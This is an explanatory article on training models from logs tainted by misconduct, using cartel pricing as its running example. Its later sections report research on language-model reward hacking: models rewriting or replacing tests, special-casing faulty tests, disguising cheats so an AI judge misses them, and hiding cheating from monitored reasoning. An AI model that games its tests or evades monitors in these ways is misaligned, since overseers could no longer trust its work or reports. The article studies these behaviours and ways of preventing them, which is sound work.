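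Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots and cars that had to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. The unlabelled data combined 1,600 bad trajectories with 100, 400 or 1,600 safe ones. The table gives the return, followed by the violation score, for four of the twelve tests.

| Task | Copying everything | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal-1 | 26.8 / 42.7 | 26.6 / 36.3 | 20.7 / 23.5 |
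| Car-Goal-3 | 35.2 / 56.2 | 35.1 / 55.5 | 34.3 / 53.1 |
| Point-Button-1 | 25.9 / 92.9 | 23.0 / 66.5 | 8.8 / 12.2 |
| Car-Button-1 | 14.1 / 132.3 | 11.8 / 116.2 | 2.3 / 35.9 |

UNIQ had the lowest violation score in all twelve tests, but the improvement was small in Car-Goal-3, and UNIQ lost most of its return in the button tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the bad actions in the button tasks left no high-return options. They also acknowledge that a bad trajectory may contain good actions, which their method does not try to extract.

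A model that learns to avoid everything typical of a cartel member's records will also avoid the ordinary business skills they contain, such as responding to costs, choosing delivery routes and judging customers' needs. The dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that treat every step of a failed trajectory as equally bad. Its method, CHALIDE, applies the penalty only where the trajectory departs from a successful strategy. *CARF* (2026) pushes robots away only from attempts that nearly succeeded. Both approaches suit misconduct that consists of separate acts, such as falsifying one entry in an otherwise honest report, but a cartel's overcharge affects every price, so there is no single point of departure to penalise.

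### Combining good and bad examples

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add known good examples. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

KL(d ‖ d_good) − α · KL(d ‖ d_bad)

where d is the distribution of situations and actions that the learned policy produces, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term draws the policy towards the good examples and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. Subtracting a divergence normally makes a problem hard to solve, because training can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. But when the two terms are expanded, the only curved part is (1 − α) Σ d log d. As long as α is no more than 1, the problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the global one. The avoidance example has a similar limit, since its loss has a minimum only while the clean records outweigh the push from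 the tainted ones.

For a single decision, the solution for α below 1 is

d(a) ∝ [d_good(a) / d_bad(a)^α]^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose lawful sellers charge 20 and 21 equally often, while the price is 20 in 5% of the bad records, 21 in 50% and 24 in 45%. With α = 0.5, the learned policy never charges 24, because no good record contains that price. But it charges 21 only 9% of the time, even though that price is lawful, because wrongdoers often charged it too.

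Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from simulated walking, hand-manipulation and kitchen tasks. In the walking tasks, training used one expert trajectory, ten bad ones and a large unlabelled set that included 30 more from experts. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's performance, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copying only the good examples | 2.9 |
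| A simple weighting method using good and bad examples | 9.2 |
| SafeDICE | 19.5 |
| Copying the unlabelled data | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, the best earlier method without bad examples | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without bad examples | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | 94.1 |

Using the bad examples added about 15 points. Strict deletion scored 2.9, which shows how badly it can fail when it leaves very little data. However, the bad examples in the walking tasks came from random or half-trained controllers, so they were bad mainly because they were unskilled. The test doesn't show that the method can separate misconduct from skill when the wrongdoers are highly competent. The method also requires accurate labels for both good and bad examples.

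Whether bad examples help depends on the problem. *Learning from Failures* (2026) identifies conditions under which training on successes and failures is strictly better than training on successes alone. It also gives counterexamples showing that guarantees for single decisions may not hold for sequences of decisions. A method that sets a good price for one week could therefore perform badly over a year in which each price affects later demand.

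### Learning to recognise misconduct from a few examples

Often an investigation has exposed some misconduct, but nobody has checked the rest of the log. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, address this situation with 50 labelled bad trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad. The labels apply to whole trajectories, so the method has to learn which actions in them were bad. It works as follows:

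1. Draw a "bag" of K short pieces from the bad trajectories and another from the unlabelled ones. In the main tests, K was 128 and each piece had five or ten steps.
2. Use a neural network to give each situation and action a violation score, and average the total scores of the pieces in each bag.
3. Train the network to give the bad bag a higher score than the unlabelled one. The loss is −log[exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_unlabelled))], where S is a bag's average.
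4. Train the policy to copy the unlabelled trajectories, each with a weight of exp(−total violation score/β). Here β is a setting that determines how sharply the weight falls.

Large bags make the comparison in the third step reliable. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is good, the chance that a bag of K whole trajectories contains at least one good one is 1 − (1 − α)^K. With α at 5%, the chance is 5% for a bag of one, 34% for a bag of eight and 99.9% for a bag of 128.

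The table shows violation scores relative to a reference policy that had access to the true rewards and violations. Lower is better, and zero matches the reference. The best baseline is whichever of four other methods scored best, one of which is copying everything.

| Task | Copying everything | Best baseline | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (speed limit) | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
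| Ant (speed limit) | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Goal (hazards) | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Circle (boundaries) | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Button (hazards) | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL was 3.7 times better than the best baseline in the median task. The median does not reflect its poor result on the circle task, where a simpler method that learned to prefer unlabelled trajectories to bad ones had far fewer violations. On the button task, SafeMIL was slightly worse than copying everything.

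If SafeMIL were applied to a cartel, it could confuse the misconduct with the conditions in which it occurred. In the 100-week example, costs are higher in the cartel weeks for reasons unrelated to the cartel. A network that compares known cartel weeks with the whole log could reduce its loss by giving high-cost weeks a high violation score. Training would then give little weight to lawful high-cost weeks, which are the most valuable for learning what to charge at those costs. A designer can reduce this risk by comparing bad and unlabelled records with similar costs.

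The same researchers published a successor in 2026. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, drop the assumption that each unlabelled trajectory is either good or bad and allow for degrees of violation. They minimise

−E[log π(a|s)] + α · E[Q(s, π(s))]

The first term trains the policy to copy the log. In the second, Q predicts the total future violations if the policy starts by taking its preferred action in situation s. OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline across six tasks, although its performance declined as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5. It also assumes that the unlabelled log consists mostly of high-return trajectories.

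Unlike SafeMIL, OSIL can move the policy away from recorded actions, but how far depends on the weight α. Suppose that the predicted violation rises by 1 for each unit of price, and that training uses squared distance to copy the log. In the constant-cost example, copying everything gives a price of 21.6, so minimising the combined loss gives 21.6 − α/2. This equals the lawful price of 20 only if α is 3.2. The bad examples indicate that lower prices are better, but only a but-for estimate shows how low the price should be.

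### Keeping a rule-breaker's skill

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use one set of demonstrations that follow the rules but may be slow or clumsy, and another that is highly effective but may break the rules. The method imitates the effective set as closely as possible, but only with actions that also appear in the rule-abiding set in similar situations. Formally, it solves

min KL(d ‖ d_skilled), subject to supp(d) ⊆ supp(d_lawful)

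The support of a distribution, supp(d), is everything it gives a probability above zero. An action has to occur among the lawful demonstrations, but it doesn't have to be common there.

Suppose careful drivers take the motorway on 5% of trips and back roads on 95%. A faster driver takes the motorway on 60%, back roads on 5%, and an illegal short cut through a pedestrian zone on 35%. DexDICE's rule removes the short cut and keeps the faster driver's proportions for the other two routes, so the model takes the motorway on 92% of trips. If the designer instead penalised deviation from the two driving patterns equally, the model would take the motorway on 44% of trips, because the careful drivers' preference for back roads would be treated as a matter of safety.

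Seo and colleagues compared the methods on 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations of each kind and a larger unlabelled set.

| Method | Tasks within the safety limit | Tasks with the best return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the effective demonstrations | 5 | 1 |
| Penalising distance from the safe demonstrations (DemoDICE-S) | 32 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |

DexDICE was therefore about as safe as the penalty method and was effective more often. The researchers also trained a real robot on 114 episodes in which a person drove it with a joystick, including ten fast runs and ten careful ones. In ten trials, the robot trained with DexDICE reached the goal every time, never came too close to an obstacle, and took 17 seconds on average. A robot trained to copy only the careful runs succeeded in eight trials and took 36 seconds. Ten trials are too few to establish a low failure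 rate.

DexDICE comes closest to removing the misconduct while keeping the skill, but it works better for forbidden acts than for excessive amounts. Suppose the clean records contain prices of 19, 20 and 21 equally often, and the cartel records contain 21 in 10% of cases and 24 in the rest. The only price in both sets is 21, so the model will always charge 21, the highest lawful price on record. The cartel records therefore still bias the model towards the top of the lawful range.

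### Honest mistakes and deliberate misconduct

All of these methods copy recorded actions or use labels to move away from them. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, instead let each recorded action stand for a set of actions that the person may have intended. Their general loss is

Σ over records (s, a) Σ over a′ in C(s, a) of −R(s, a′) · log π(a′|s)

C(s, a) is the set of possible intended actions, and R is a weight between 0 and 1. In ordinary copying, C contains only the recorded action and R is 1. Deletion sets R to 0 for tainted records, and reweighting uses values in between. Relabelling also fits the formula if C contains only the but-for action, although Sagheb and Losey do not discuss that use. Avoidance would require negative weights.

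In Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, C contains every action within a distance Δ of the recorded one. R is the probability that the model currently gives to each action in C, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore favours a policy that chooses confidently and consistently while staying within Δ of the demonstrations. At Δ = 0, this is ordinary copying. As Δ grows, the policy becomes simpler, until it no longer has to follow the demonstrations at all. Sagheb and Losey recommend values of Δ between 0.2 and 0.5 after scaling all actions to a standard range, with higher values for less skilled teachers.

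Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC with demonstrations from 20 people. It performed 10% better than ordinary copying in a driving task at a junction and 39% better at balancing a pole. On an existing dataset of people controlling a robot arm to move a can, it performed 21% better. The 20 participants also steered a real robot arm to play air hockey for two minutes each. Sagheb and Losey trained each method 50 times on samples of the air hockey data, and Counter-BC hit the puck more often than the three alternatives.

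Counter-BC assumes that each recorded action equals the ideal action plus an error, and that all the teachers were trying to demonstrate the same task. These assumptions are reasonable for people who try to hit a puck and miss. They may also suit breaches caused by carelessness, such as a clerk misreading a price list, but they don't suit cartel pricing, because cartel members intend to charge the cartel price.

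At a constant cost of 5, the clean records contain a price of 20 and the cartel records one of 24. With Δ = 2, the sets run from 18 to 22 and from 22 to 26. The only price in both is 22, so a policy that always charges 22 has the lowest loss. Its excess of 2 over the clean price is worse than the 1.6 from copying everything. With Δ = 4, every price from 20 to 24 is in both sets, and the loss does not favour 20 over the others. If the log contains only cartel weeks, the method will treat 24 as the price the seller meant to charge, which is correct but does not help remove the cartel's markup.

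Sagheb and Losey note that if demonstrators have different goals, their method, Counter-BC, will probably learn only one goal. They suggest dividing the data by intention first. Marking regimes as lawful or unlawful does that, and a designer could then use Counter-BC to smooth out honest errors in the lawful records.

A set could also represent uncertainty about a but-for estimate. For a recorded price of 26, for example, C could be the range of 20.8 to 24.8 implied by the Stuttgart court's corridor, and training could then use whichever price in that range best fits the clean records. This adaptation is untested, and without clean records at similar costs, the choice within the range would be arbitrary.

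### Situations with no acceptable action on record

All these methods have trouble with situations in which nobody in the log behaved acceptably. If every record at a cost of 6 has a price of 26, deletion leaves the model to extrapolate from other costs, while reweighting still teaches it to charge 26. Avoidance moves the price away from 26 but doesn't specify a direction, since 30 is as far from 26 as 22 is. Relabelling gives a specific price, but that price is only as good as the estimate used to set it.

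The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can imitate its demonstrations accurately and still fail in situations they do not cover, so a low training error does not rule out failure in use. DexDICE guarantees in theory that an ideal policy will, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region, but the trained policy can still give some probability to any action. Seo and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing each proposed action with a nearby one from the safe set, though they acknowledge that a robot may reach a situation where that set is empty.

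A rule can sometimes supply a target that the log lacks. If a competitor proposes a joint price increase and everyone in the log accepted such proposals, the designer can require the model to refuse, because the law requires refusal. The law does not determine what price to charge afterwards, so for that the designer needs a but-for estimate, a cautious limit such as a price ceiling, or a person to decide.

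The designer has to specify when the model should stop and refer a decision to a person. One possible trigger is a high standard error on the but-for estimate. With the 60 clean weeks used earlier (a price scatter of 1 and a cost variance of 0.72), a limit of 0.3 would refer every decision where the cost is below about 3.2 or above about 6.8. But the standard error can be small even when the estimating equation is wrong, so the model should also refer decisions when no clean record is similar or when different estimation methods give conflicting results. If these triggers are too sensitive, the reviewer may get so many cases that they approve them without much thought.

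The choice of reviewer matters as much as the trigger. A sales manager who helped run the cartel may choose the cartel price again. Even an honest reviewer may have come to see that price as normal, as the engineers in Ticino did. The designer should choose somebody independent of the cartel and show them the costs and the range of but-for estimates, but not the cartel price, which could influence their judgement.

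The reviewer's decisions can then become clean records for the situations where the log had none. *Physical AI* describes a similar approach, interactive imitation learning, in which an expert supervises the situations that a learned policy reaches. If the reviewer's decisions are sound, the model should need less help as these records accumulate. When a decision cannot wait for a person, the designer has to set a default in advance, such as keeping the last price a reviewer approved.

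## When deleting bad examples from language-model data is not enough

Developers also train language models on fixed logs, many of which are transcripts of a task, a model's written reasoning and its answer. Typically, a strong model solves thousands of problems, and a weaker model learns to imitate the transcripts. Some transcripts show cheating. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may rewrite the tests instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training while defeating its purpose.

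The usual remedy is to delete the transcripts that show cheating. This is sensible because cheating can spread from one kind of task to another. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model on cheats that did minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%, although all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure. Developers also act against cheating in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the developers of two recent models gave confirmed cheats a reward of zero, and that these cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training.

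Even a small share of cheating transcripts can have a large effect, though cheating may be becoming rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### A case where deletion worked

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a test around an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that tests the solution. It can solve the problem, or cheat by changing the target or making the test always pass. A separate check shows whether the solution is correct, so the researchers could measure cheating exactly.

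Researchers collected 16,000 transcripts from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these, or 1.2%, had passed by cheating. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, and it did so when it could not find a correct solution.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without first being trained on the transcripts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but after Khalifa and colleagues trained it on the transcripts, the same reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to over 96%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after training on the transcripts. In a further test with smaller models, the researchers kept the number of transcripts at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the transcripts showed cheating, and at roughly 50% when the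 share was 10% or 20%.

The researchers then deleted every cheating transcript, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining data, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, even though it would still have earned the full reward. The model's true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any remedy they tried. A strict prompt instruction against changing the tests also suppressed cheating, but real performance fell to zero. Penalties for detected cheating preserved performance better than this instruction did.

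This is strong evidence for deletion when, as here, researchers can check every answer exactly and the model does not cheat without the transcripts. The 190 or so bad transcripts were probably this model's only source of cheating. But Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat on about 60% of problems without seeing any transcripts, so deleting bad transcripts would not have removed the source of its cheating.

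### Cheating learned from honest answers

In 2025, another group of researchers managed to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, a program had to treat the wrong test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. The experiment had four steps:

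1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if this requires special cases, and that it will get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its answers were cheats.
2. Generate ten answers to each problem, select honest ones and delete any cheats that remain. An AI judge did the sorting. The researchers then checked many answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that it had missed, which left 146 examples.
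3. Train one copy of the model on these examples with the encouraging prompt still attached, and another copy with the prompt removed.
4. Test both copies on new problems of the same kind.

The copy trained with the prompt attached cheated less than the original model, while the copy trained without it cheated more, nearly as much as a model trained entirely on cheats. That last comparison overstates the effect, because the model trained on cheats had the encouraging prompt attached during training and could have learned to cheat only when told to.

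The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered writing a workaround for the wrong results, then decided to implement the correct logic first. A model that learns to reason this way may decide differently on another problem.

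The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than with it. This counts against the idea that the answers contained only a hidden statistical signature of GPT-4o-mini, because such signatures pass mainly between copies of the same model. Training on the answers without the reasoning would have tested this more directly, but the researchers did not do that.

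One objection is that the change of prompt drives the effect. It does, since both copies learned from the same answers and only one cheated more. A model trained without a prompt on answers it produced with one will behave partly as if the prompt were still there, and developers sometimes use this deliberately to build instructions into a model. The researchers largely agreed with this account, and said that their mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models cheat today. They were surprised that the effect survived the deletion of every cheat. The experiment therefore shows that deletion can fail when the remaining answers come from conditions that encouraged cheating and the training data no longer mention those conditions. It does not show that deletion generally fails, and it covered only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

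A designer could also delete transcripts whose reasoning considers cheating, but penalising such reasoning during training is riskier. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The pressure cut hacking-related terms by 61% but raised the share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

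### Full cheats and attempted cheats

Deletion can also fail when its definition of cheating is too narrow, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 992 programming problems. At each of 400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, without written reasoning. The prompt named the function that ran the tests, and an answer that defined its own function with that name replaced the real tests.

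An answer earned 0.5 points for being valid code and another 3 for passing the tests. Without intervention, all ten training runs ended in cheating. The researchers used perfect labels to drop every full cheat from the training data, but cheating still broke out in four of ten runs. The table shows what their filter removed.

| Answer (valid code) | Points | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tests alone and is correct | 3.5 | Kept |
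| Leaves the tests alone and is wrong | 0.5 | Kept |
| Replaces the tests and is correct | 3.5 | Kept |
| Replaces the tests and fails its own version | 0.5 | Kept |
| Replaces the tests, passes its own version, but is wrong | 3.5 | Dropped |

Wong and colleagues explain that dropping cheats from the training data does not teach the model that cheating is bad. A correct answer that also replaced the tests earned as much as an honest one, so training reinforced both the solution and the replacement. The more often a model replaces the tests, the more likely it is to do so on a problem it cannot solve, which is a full cheat.

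A penalty does teach this, if the detector is good enough. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points. A cheat scores 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and that the detector wrongly penalises 10% of the time, averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honesty scores higher. If the filter drops cheats instead, they receive neither reward nor penalty, and training never compares them with honest attempts.

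This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random, so the model cannot learn to exploit them. With realistic detectors, most penalised runs still ended in cheating. When another language model was the judge, the model being trained learned to make its cheats look innocent. The share of cheats followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss a cheat.

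Filtering out bad examples can fail when the labels are imperfect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models trained with all detected cheats filtered out still cheated, but almost always in ways the detector could not identify.

Wong and colleagues recommend a stricter filter that also removes many attempted cheats, although it discards some honest answers too. This is similar to leaving doubtful weeks out of a seller's clean period. They also found that easier problems helped, probably because honest answers earned the reward more often. On an easier set, cheating emerged in 60% of the runs without a detector instead of all of them. But no method they tried eliminated cheating without reducing performance.

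### Why the results differ

In all three experiments, the researchers removed every answer that met their definition of cheating. The experiments differ in where the answers came from and what remained after the deletion.

| | Encouraging prompt removed | Wong and colleagues | Khalifa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Source of the answers | Same model, told to pass the tests at any cost | Same model, during training | o4-mini, not told to cheat |
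| Left after deletion | Reasoning about how to pass the tests | Attempts to replace the tests | Mostly ordinary solutions |
| Cheating after training | More than before training | In 4 of 10 runs | Near zero |

Deletion probably works when cheating is confined to the deleted records, and fails when whatever caused the cheating also shaped the records that remain. The model o4-mini cheated as a last resort on problems it could not solve, so it was unlikely to tamper with the test on problems it could. Khalifa and colleagues had also discarded every transcript that failed the test, including any failed attempts to cheat, whereas Wong and colleagues' filter kept such attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, the prompt encouraging cheating applied to every answer, honest or not.

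The timing of the filtering also matters. Khalifa and colleagues cleaned a fixed set of transcripts once, before reinforcement learning began. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the model kept producing its own training data, so a habit that survived the filter at one step could become more common at the next. A designer who trains only on a fixed log avoids this feedback.

These explanations are inferences, because the experiments also used different models and tasks. A better test would be to generate the Countdown-Code transcripts twice, with and without a prompt that encourages cheating, delete the cheating transcripts from both sets, and train a copy of the same model on each set.

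### Recontextualization

Some of the researchers who made a model cheat by removing an encouraging prompt have also used a change of prompt to do the opposite. In their method, recontextualization, the prompt used in training is more permissive of misconduct than the one that produced the answers:

1. Generate answers with a neutral prompt or one that discourages the misconduct, such as an instruction to be honest.
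2. Score the answers with the usual reward, even if it has known flaws.
3. Replace the prompt with a more permissive one, such as an instruction to lie. If the first prompt discouraged misconduct, a neutral one is enough.
4. Train the model to give the high-scoring answers in response to the new prompt, and repeat.

The model learns to be honest even when the prompt permits lying if the answer is honest, but if the answer is a lie that the reward missed, it learns to lie only when permitted. The GPT-4o-mini experiment did the reverse, starting with a prompt that encouraged cheating and then removing it, and cheating became more common.

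The researchers tested the method in four settings. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request and then trained on the one that scored best on a flawed measure, such as a count of keywords. Ordinary training increased gaming of the measure, while recontextualization reduced it below its starting level. Using the same prompt to generate answers and to train always made gaming worse, even when the prompt discouraged it. A general instruction to overfit to the scoring criteria worked better than a description of the specific cheat, so a designer may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

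The method also reduced special-casing in programming problems with a wrong test, and flattery in a model trained with a reward for flattering users. The fourth setting used a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, and training gave undetected lies a higher reward than the truth. Recontextualization reduced lying and gave the highest true reward. However, the researchers later found that part of this benefit came from a technical side effect that weakened training, and that unrelated prompts worked about as well. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced lying more, from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization.

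The method sometimes made models slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had trained on honest answers paired with instructions to lie. It also made misbehaviour harder to induce, which developers sometimes need to do when looking for flaws. The researchers do not know whether the benefit lasts through long training runs.

A designer with a historical log cannot carry out the first step, because the actions already exist. The third step is still possible, and a related method called inoculation prompting applies it to fixed data. During training, the designer adds an instruction that requests the misconduct, then removes it when the model is in use. Khalifa and colleagues tried a version of this during reinforcement learning. It nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but deleting the bad transcripts preserved real performance better.

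### Documents that describe cheating

A model trained on a log with no cheating in it can still learn to cheat if it also trains on texts about cheating. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used one model to write two large sets of documents. One set described Claude, the company's language model, as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never did this. Neither set contained an example of the behaviour. The researchers continued training several other models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat.

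| Share of answers with reward hacking | Before | After "prone to cheat" documents | After "never cheats" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested (XL) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The documents about cheating did not increase cheating in one of the other models, and the documents about honesty did not reduce it in the smallest model. More serious cheating remained very rare. After minimal further training to format its answers, the Haiku model trained on the documents about cheating tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

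Realistic further training removed most of the harm. Attempts to replace tests fell to about zero, and any remaining increase in milder cheating was small. But when ordinary training was followed by an exercise that rewarded cheating, models that had been trained on documents about cheating still showed much more reward-seeking than the others. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. Each set of documents contained around 90 million to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), and discussion of cheating was far more concentrated in them than in an ordinary training set.

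Documents that describe good conduct could supplement deletion, but their effect is limited. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with otherwise good behaviour. They were meant to keep a model that later learned to cheat at programming from misbehaving in other ways, but they did not.

### Selecting by outcome and by regime

These experiments suggest a distinction between selecting by outcome and selecting by regime, which also matters for cartel logs. Selecting by outcome deletes the records that look bad, such as false solutions or very high prices, while selecting by regime deletes everything produced under the bad conditions, whatever it looks like. The parallel between language models and cartels is an untested inference.

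Suppose in a variant of the 100-week log, the 60 clean weeks are divided equally between costs of 4, 5 and 6, with lawful prices of 18, 20 and 22. The 40 cartel weeks are divided equally between costs of 4 and 6, and the cartel adds 4 to the lawful price, so its prices are 22 and 26. A designer who deletes every price above 22, the highest lawful price, removes the cartel weeks with a cost of 6 but keeps those with a cost of 4. At that cost, the log has 20 weeks at 18 and 20 weeks at 22, so a model that learns the average price will charge 20, which is 2 more than the lawful price. If the designer instead deletes all the cartel weeks, 61 to 100, the model will charge the correct price of 18.

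A filter that compared each price with its cost would also catch these weeks, but it could miss an overcharge that was small compared with the normal variation in prices. A cartel can also make its bids respond to costs as competitive bids do, as the Ticino road builders did.

Like the cartel agreement, the encouraging prompt in the GPT-4o-mini experiment influenced every action but is missing from the data, so a model learns the resulting behaviour as normal. The copy trained with the prompt attached cheated less, which suggests another option when a designer cannot do without the data from a whole regime. The designer could add an input that marks each record as lawful or unlawful, like the dummy variable in a damages regression, and always set it to lawful when the model is in use. Some of the misconduct may still carry over.

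The comparison with cartel prices is imperfect. A price is only a number, so if a cartel member happened to charge exactly the but-for price one week, copying that price would do no harm. A correct program, however, can come with reasoning that teaches a model to look for cheats. Logs that contain text, such as sales calls or emails in which staff discuss what rivals have agreed to charge, are a closer parallel. The researchers also knew exactly which answers came from the encouraging prompt, while the dates of a cartel's effects usually have to be estimated.

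Selecting by regime can also waste good data. If Khalifa and colleagues had discarded everything from o4-mini because it sometimes cheated, they would have lost all 15,599 transcripts to remove about 190. Deleting by outcome was the better choice there because an exact check could find every cheat, but no such check exists for whether a price is lawful.

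## Testing the targets and the trained model

Nobody can observe the lawful price for a tainted week, so a designer has to test the targets indirectly, mainly by applying the method that produced them to a period where the right answer is known. If the method fails there, the targets are probably wrong too. Passing is weaker evidence, because the tainted period may differ from the test period in ways that no test can detect. The designer must also test the trained model separately, because a model that has learned the misconduct can look more accurate than one that has not.

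### Predicting clean periods

The simplest check is to predict held-out clean records. If the designer has already used some of those records to choose the variables, as White and colleagues recommend, the final test needs a fresh set, because the chosen variables are the ones that happened to do well on the first.

In the 100-week log, for example, a rule that adds 15 to the unit cost and a rule that multiplies it by four both fit the averages from the clean weeks. In a held-out clean week with a unit cost of 5.5, the lawful price is 21, but the first rule predicts 20.5 and the second predicts 22. The designer can reject both rules before using either on the cartel weeks.

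Holding out random weeks makes the test too easy, because the weeks on either side stay in the fit. The cartel lasted 40 weeks in a row and costs were high throughout, so the designer should run one test that holds out a long unbroken stretch and another that holds out the clean weeks with the highest costs. The average signed error within groups of similar records matters more than the typical size of an error. Training will largely average out predictions that scatter by 1 around the right price, but if predictions are 1 too high in every high-cost week, the model will learn to overcharge when costs are high.

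A held-out test cannot reveal a fault that exists only in the tainted records, such as an input that the cartel changed.

### Pretending that misconduct began at a false date

A placebo test estimates the effect of misconduct that did not happen, so the right answer is zero. In the 100-week log, a designer could pretend that the cartel began in week 31 and compare weeks 31–60 with weeks 1–30. If cost averaged 4.5 in weeks 1–30 and 5.5 in weeks 31–60, a model that ignored cost would produce an "overcharge" of 2. Repeating the test with many false dates shows how large an effect the method tends to estimate when there is none. The estimate for the actual cartel should be well above that.

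Imhof and colleagues ran placebo tests in their study of the Ticino road builders, whose bids followed costs much as competitive bids do. They used double machine learning, which compares two periods after using random forests (combinations of many decision trees) to account for distance, workload and other influences. The table shows the estimated effects on the logarithm of the bid, with standard errors in brackets. An effect of 0.07 means the bid is about 7% higher.

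| Years used | False start | All bids | Lowest bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 2002 | −0.02 (0.12) | 0.07 (0.18) |
| 2000–2003 | 2002 | 0.04 (0.19) | −0.01 (0.26) |
| 2001–2004 | 2003 | −0.07 (0.15) | 0.14 (0.35) |

None of the effects differs significantly from zero, which the researchers take as support for their damage estimates. But the cartel operated in all of these years, so the tests show only that its later bids resembled its earlier ones after adjusting for costs. The damage estimates depend on a different assumption, that competitive bids in the year after the collapse resemble the bids the same firms would have made in 1999–2005 without a cartel. If asphalt had become cheaper in 2005, the damage estimates would be too high and the placebo tests would still find no significant effect.

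The tests are also imprecise. The most precise one has a 95% confidence interval of −22% to +23%. The lowest bids determined what the canton paid, and for those bids in the same years the interval is −25% to +53%. The tests could therefore have missed a false effect half as large as the researchers' main estimates.

A false date inside the clean period would be more informative, because it would test whether lawful behaviour was stable. In Ticino this would have meant splitting 40 competitive tenders into two groups of about 20. A designer with 60 clean weeks could make this split more easily. A designer with fewer could run the placebo test on a comparable market that had no cartel.

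### Varying the choices

Sensitivity analysis repeats the estimate with other reasonable dates, comparators and controls. Imhof and colleagues varied the years and the method, with these results for the price increase:

| Method and years | All bids | Lowest bids |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 2004–2006 | 80% | 56% |
| Machine learning, 2003–2006 | 88% | 61% |
| Machine learning, 2001–2006 | 95% | 92% |
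| Machine learning, 1999–2006 | 94% | 83% |
| Linear regression with a time trend, 1999–2006 | 45% | 56% |

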